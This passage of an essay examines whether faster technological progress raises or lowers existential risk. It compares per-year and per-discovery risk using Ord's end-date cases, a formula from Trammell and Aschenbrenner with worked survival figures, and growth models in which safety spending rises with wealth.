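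If only the dates move, though, this trade-off disappears. Safety research arrives earlier by the same amount as everything else, so AI is as dangerous at its new date as it would have been at the old one. Existing people then gain little from a later date unless the danger is close to Bostrom's limit.

### Risk per year and risk per discovery

Ord's fixed and moving end dates are extreme cases. Nobody knows the real end date, so we can only estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Some of that chance depends on how long people stay in a dangerous situation. As the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The risk from nuclear stockpiles plausibly builds up over time in the same way. Other dangers come from taking a particular step, such as running a new experiment on a virus or switching on an AI system whose effects nobody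 can predict.

Suppose humanity faces a 0.2 per cent risk of extinction each year for a hundred years and is safe after that. Its chance of survival is about 82 per cent. If everything happens ten times faster, the dangerous period lasts ten years and the chance rises to 98 per cent. Suppose instead that the danger comes from ten discoveries, each with a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone. The chance of survival is then about 82 per cent whether the discoveries take a century or a decade.

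The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner have a formula that covers both cases. In slides for a talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) let the risk at any moment be $\dot A^{\zeta} f(A)$, where $A$ is the level of technology, $\dot A$ is how fast it is rising, and $f(A)$ is how dangerous that level is. Going $\gamma$ times faster multiplies the risk at each level by $\gamma^{\zeta}$ but divides the time spent there by $\gamma$. The total risk therefore changes by a factor of $\gamma^{\zeta - 1}$. With a total risk of 0.2 at the normal pace, a tenfold speed-up gives these results:

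| What the risk depends on | $\zeta$ | Total risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent at each level | 0 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Number of discoveries | 1 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Discoveries, with extra danger from haste | 2 | 2 | 14% |

The chance of survival is $e^{-X}$, where $X$ is the total risk. The last row would apply if running ten dangerous experiments at once were riskier than running them in a row, perhaps because nobody could learn from one before starting the next.

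An advancement that Ord's simple formula counts as a loss can be a gain if it lets us skip a year of extinction risk. Suppose this year is worth 1 and carries a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction, and the rest of the future is worth a million if we survive. By skipping the year, we lose 1 but avoid an expected loss of 1,000. This works only if skipping the year also avoids the danger. It does for natural disasters, but they are too rare to matter much. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural risk of human extinction is below one in 870,000 per year.

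It also works only if later years are safer. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, presents a growth model in which they can be. As people get richer, they gain less from buying more and value staying alive more, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk first rises with technology, then falls as safety spending catches up. Faster growth makes the world more dangerous at first but gets people through the dangerous period sooner. Stopping growth would be worse in the long run, because the yearly risk would stay constant and a catastrophe would eventually kill everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, illustrate this by imagining that a disaster returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

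The model assumes that societies buy safety once they can afford it. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2020 model, objects that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and may keep doing so however rich they become. Aschenbrenner himself found that under some assumptions a catastrophe might be impossible to avoid. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers such a world, in which AI is in charge and nothing reduces the risk, so the yearly danger keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption. If that world grew ten times faster, its expected end would come about three times sooner. People would lose less time than in Ord's moving-end case, where the end would come ten times sooner.

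The benefit of shortening a dangerous period also depends on safety measures speeding up along with technology, as they would if only the dates moved. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on the same dates however fast technology advances. In that case, faster technology reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero.
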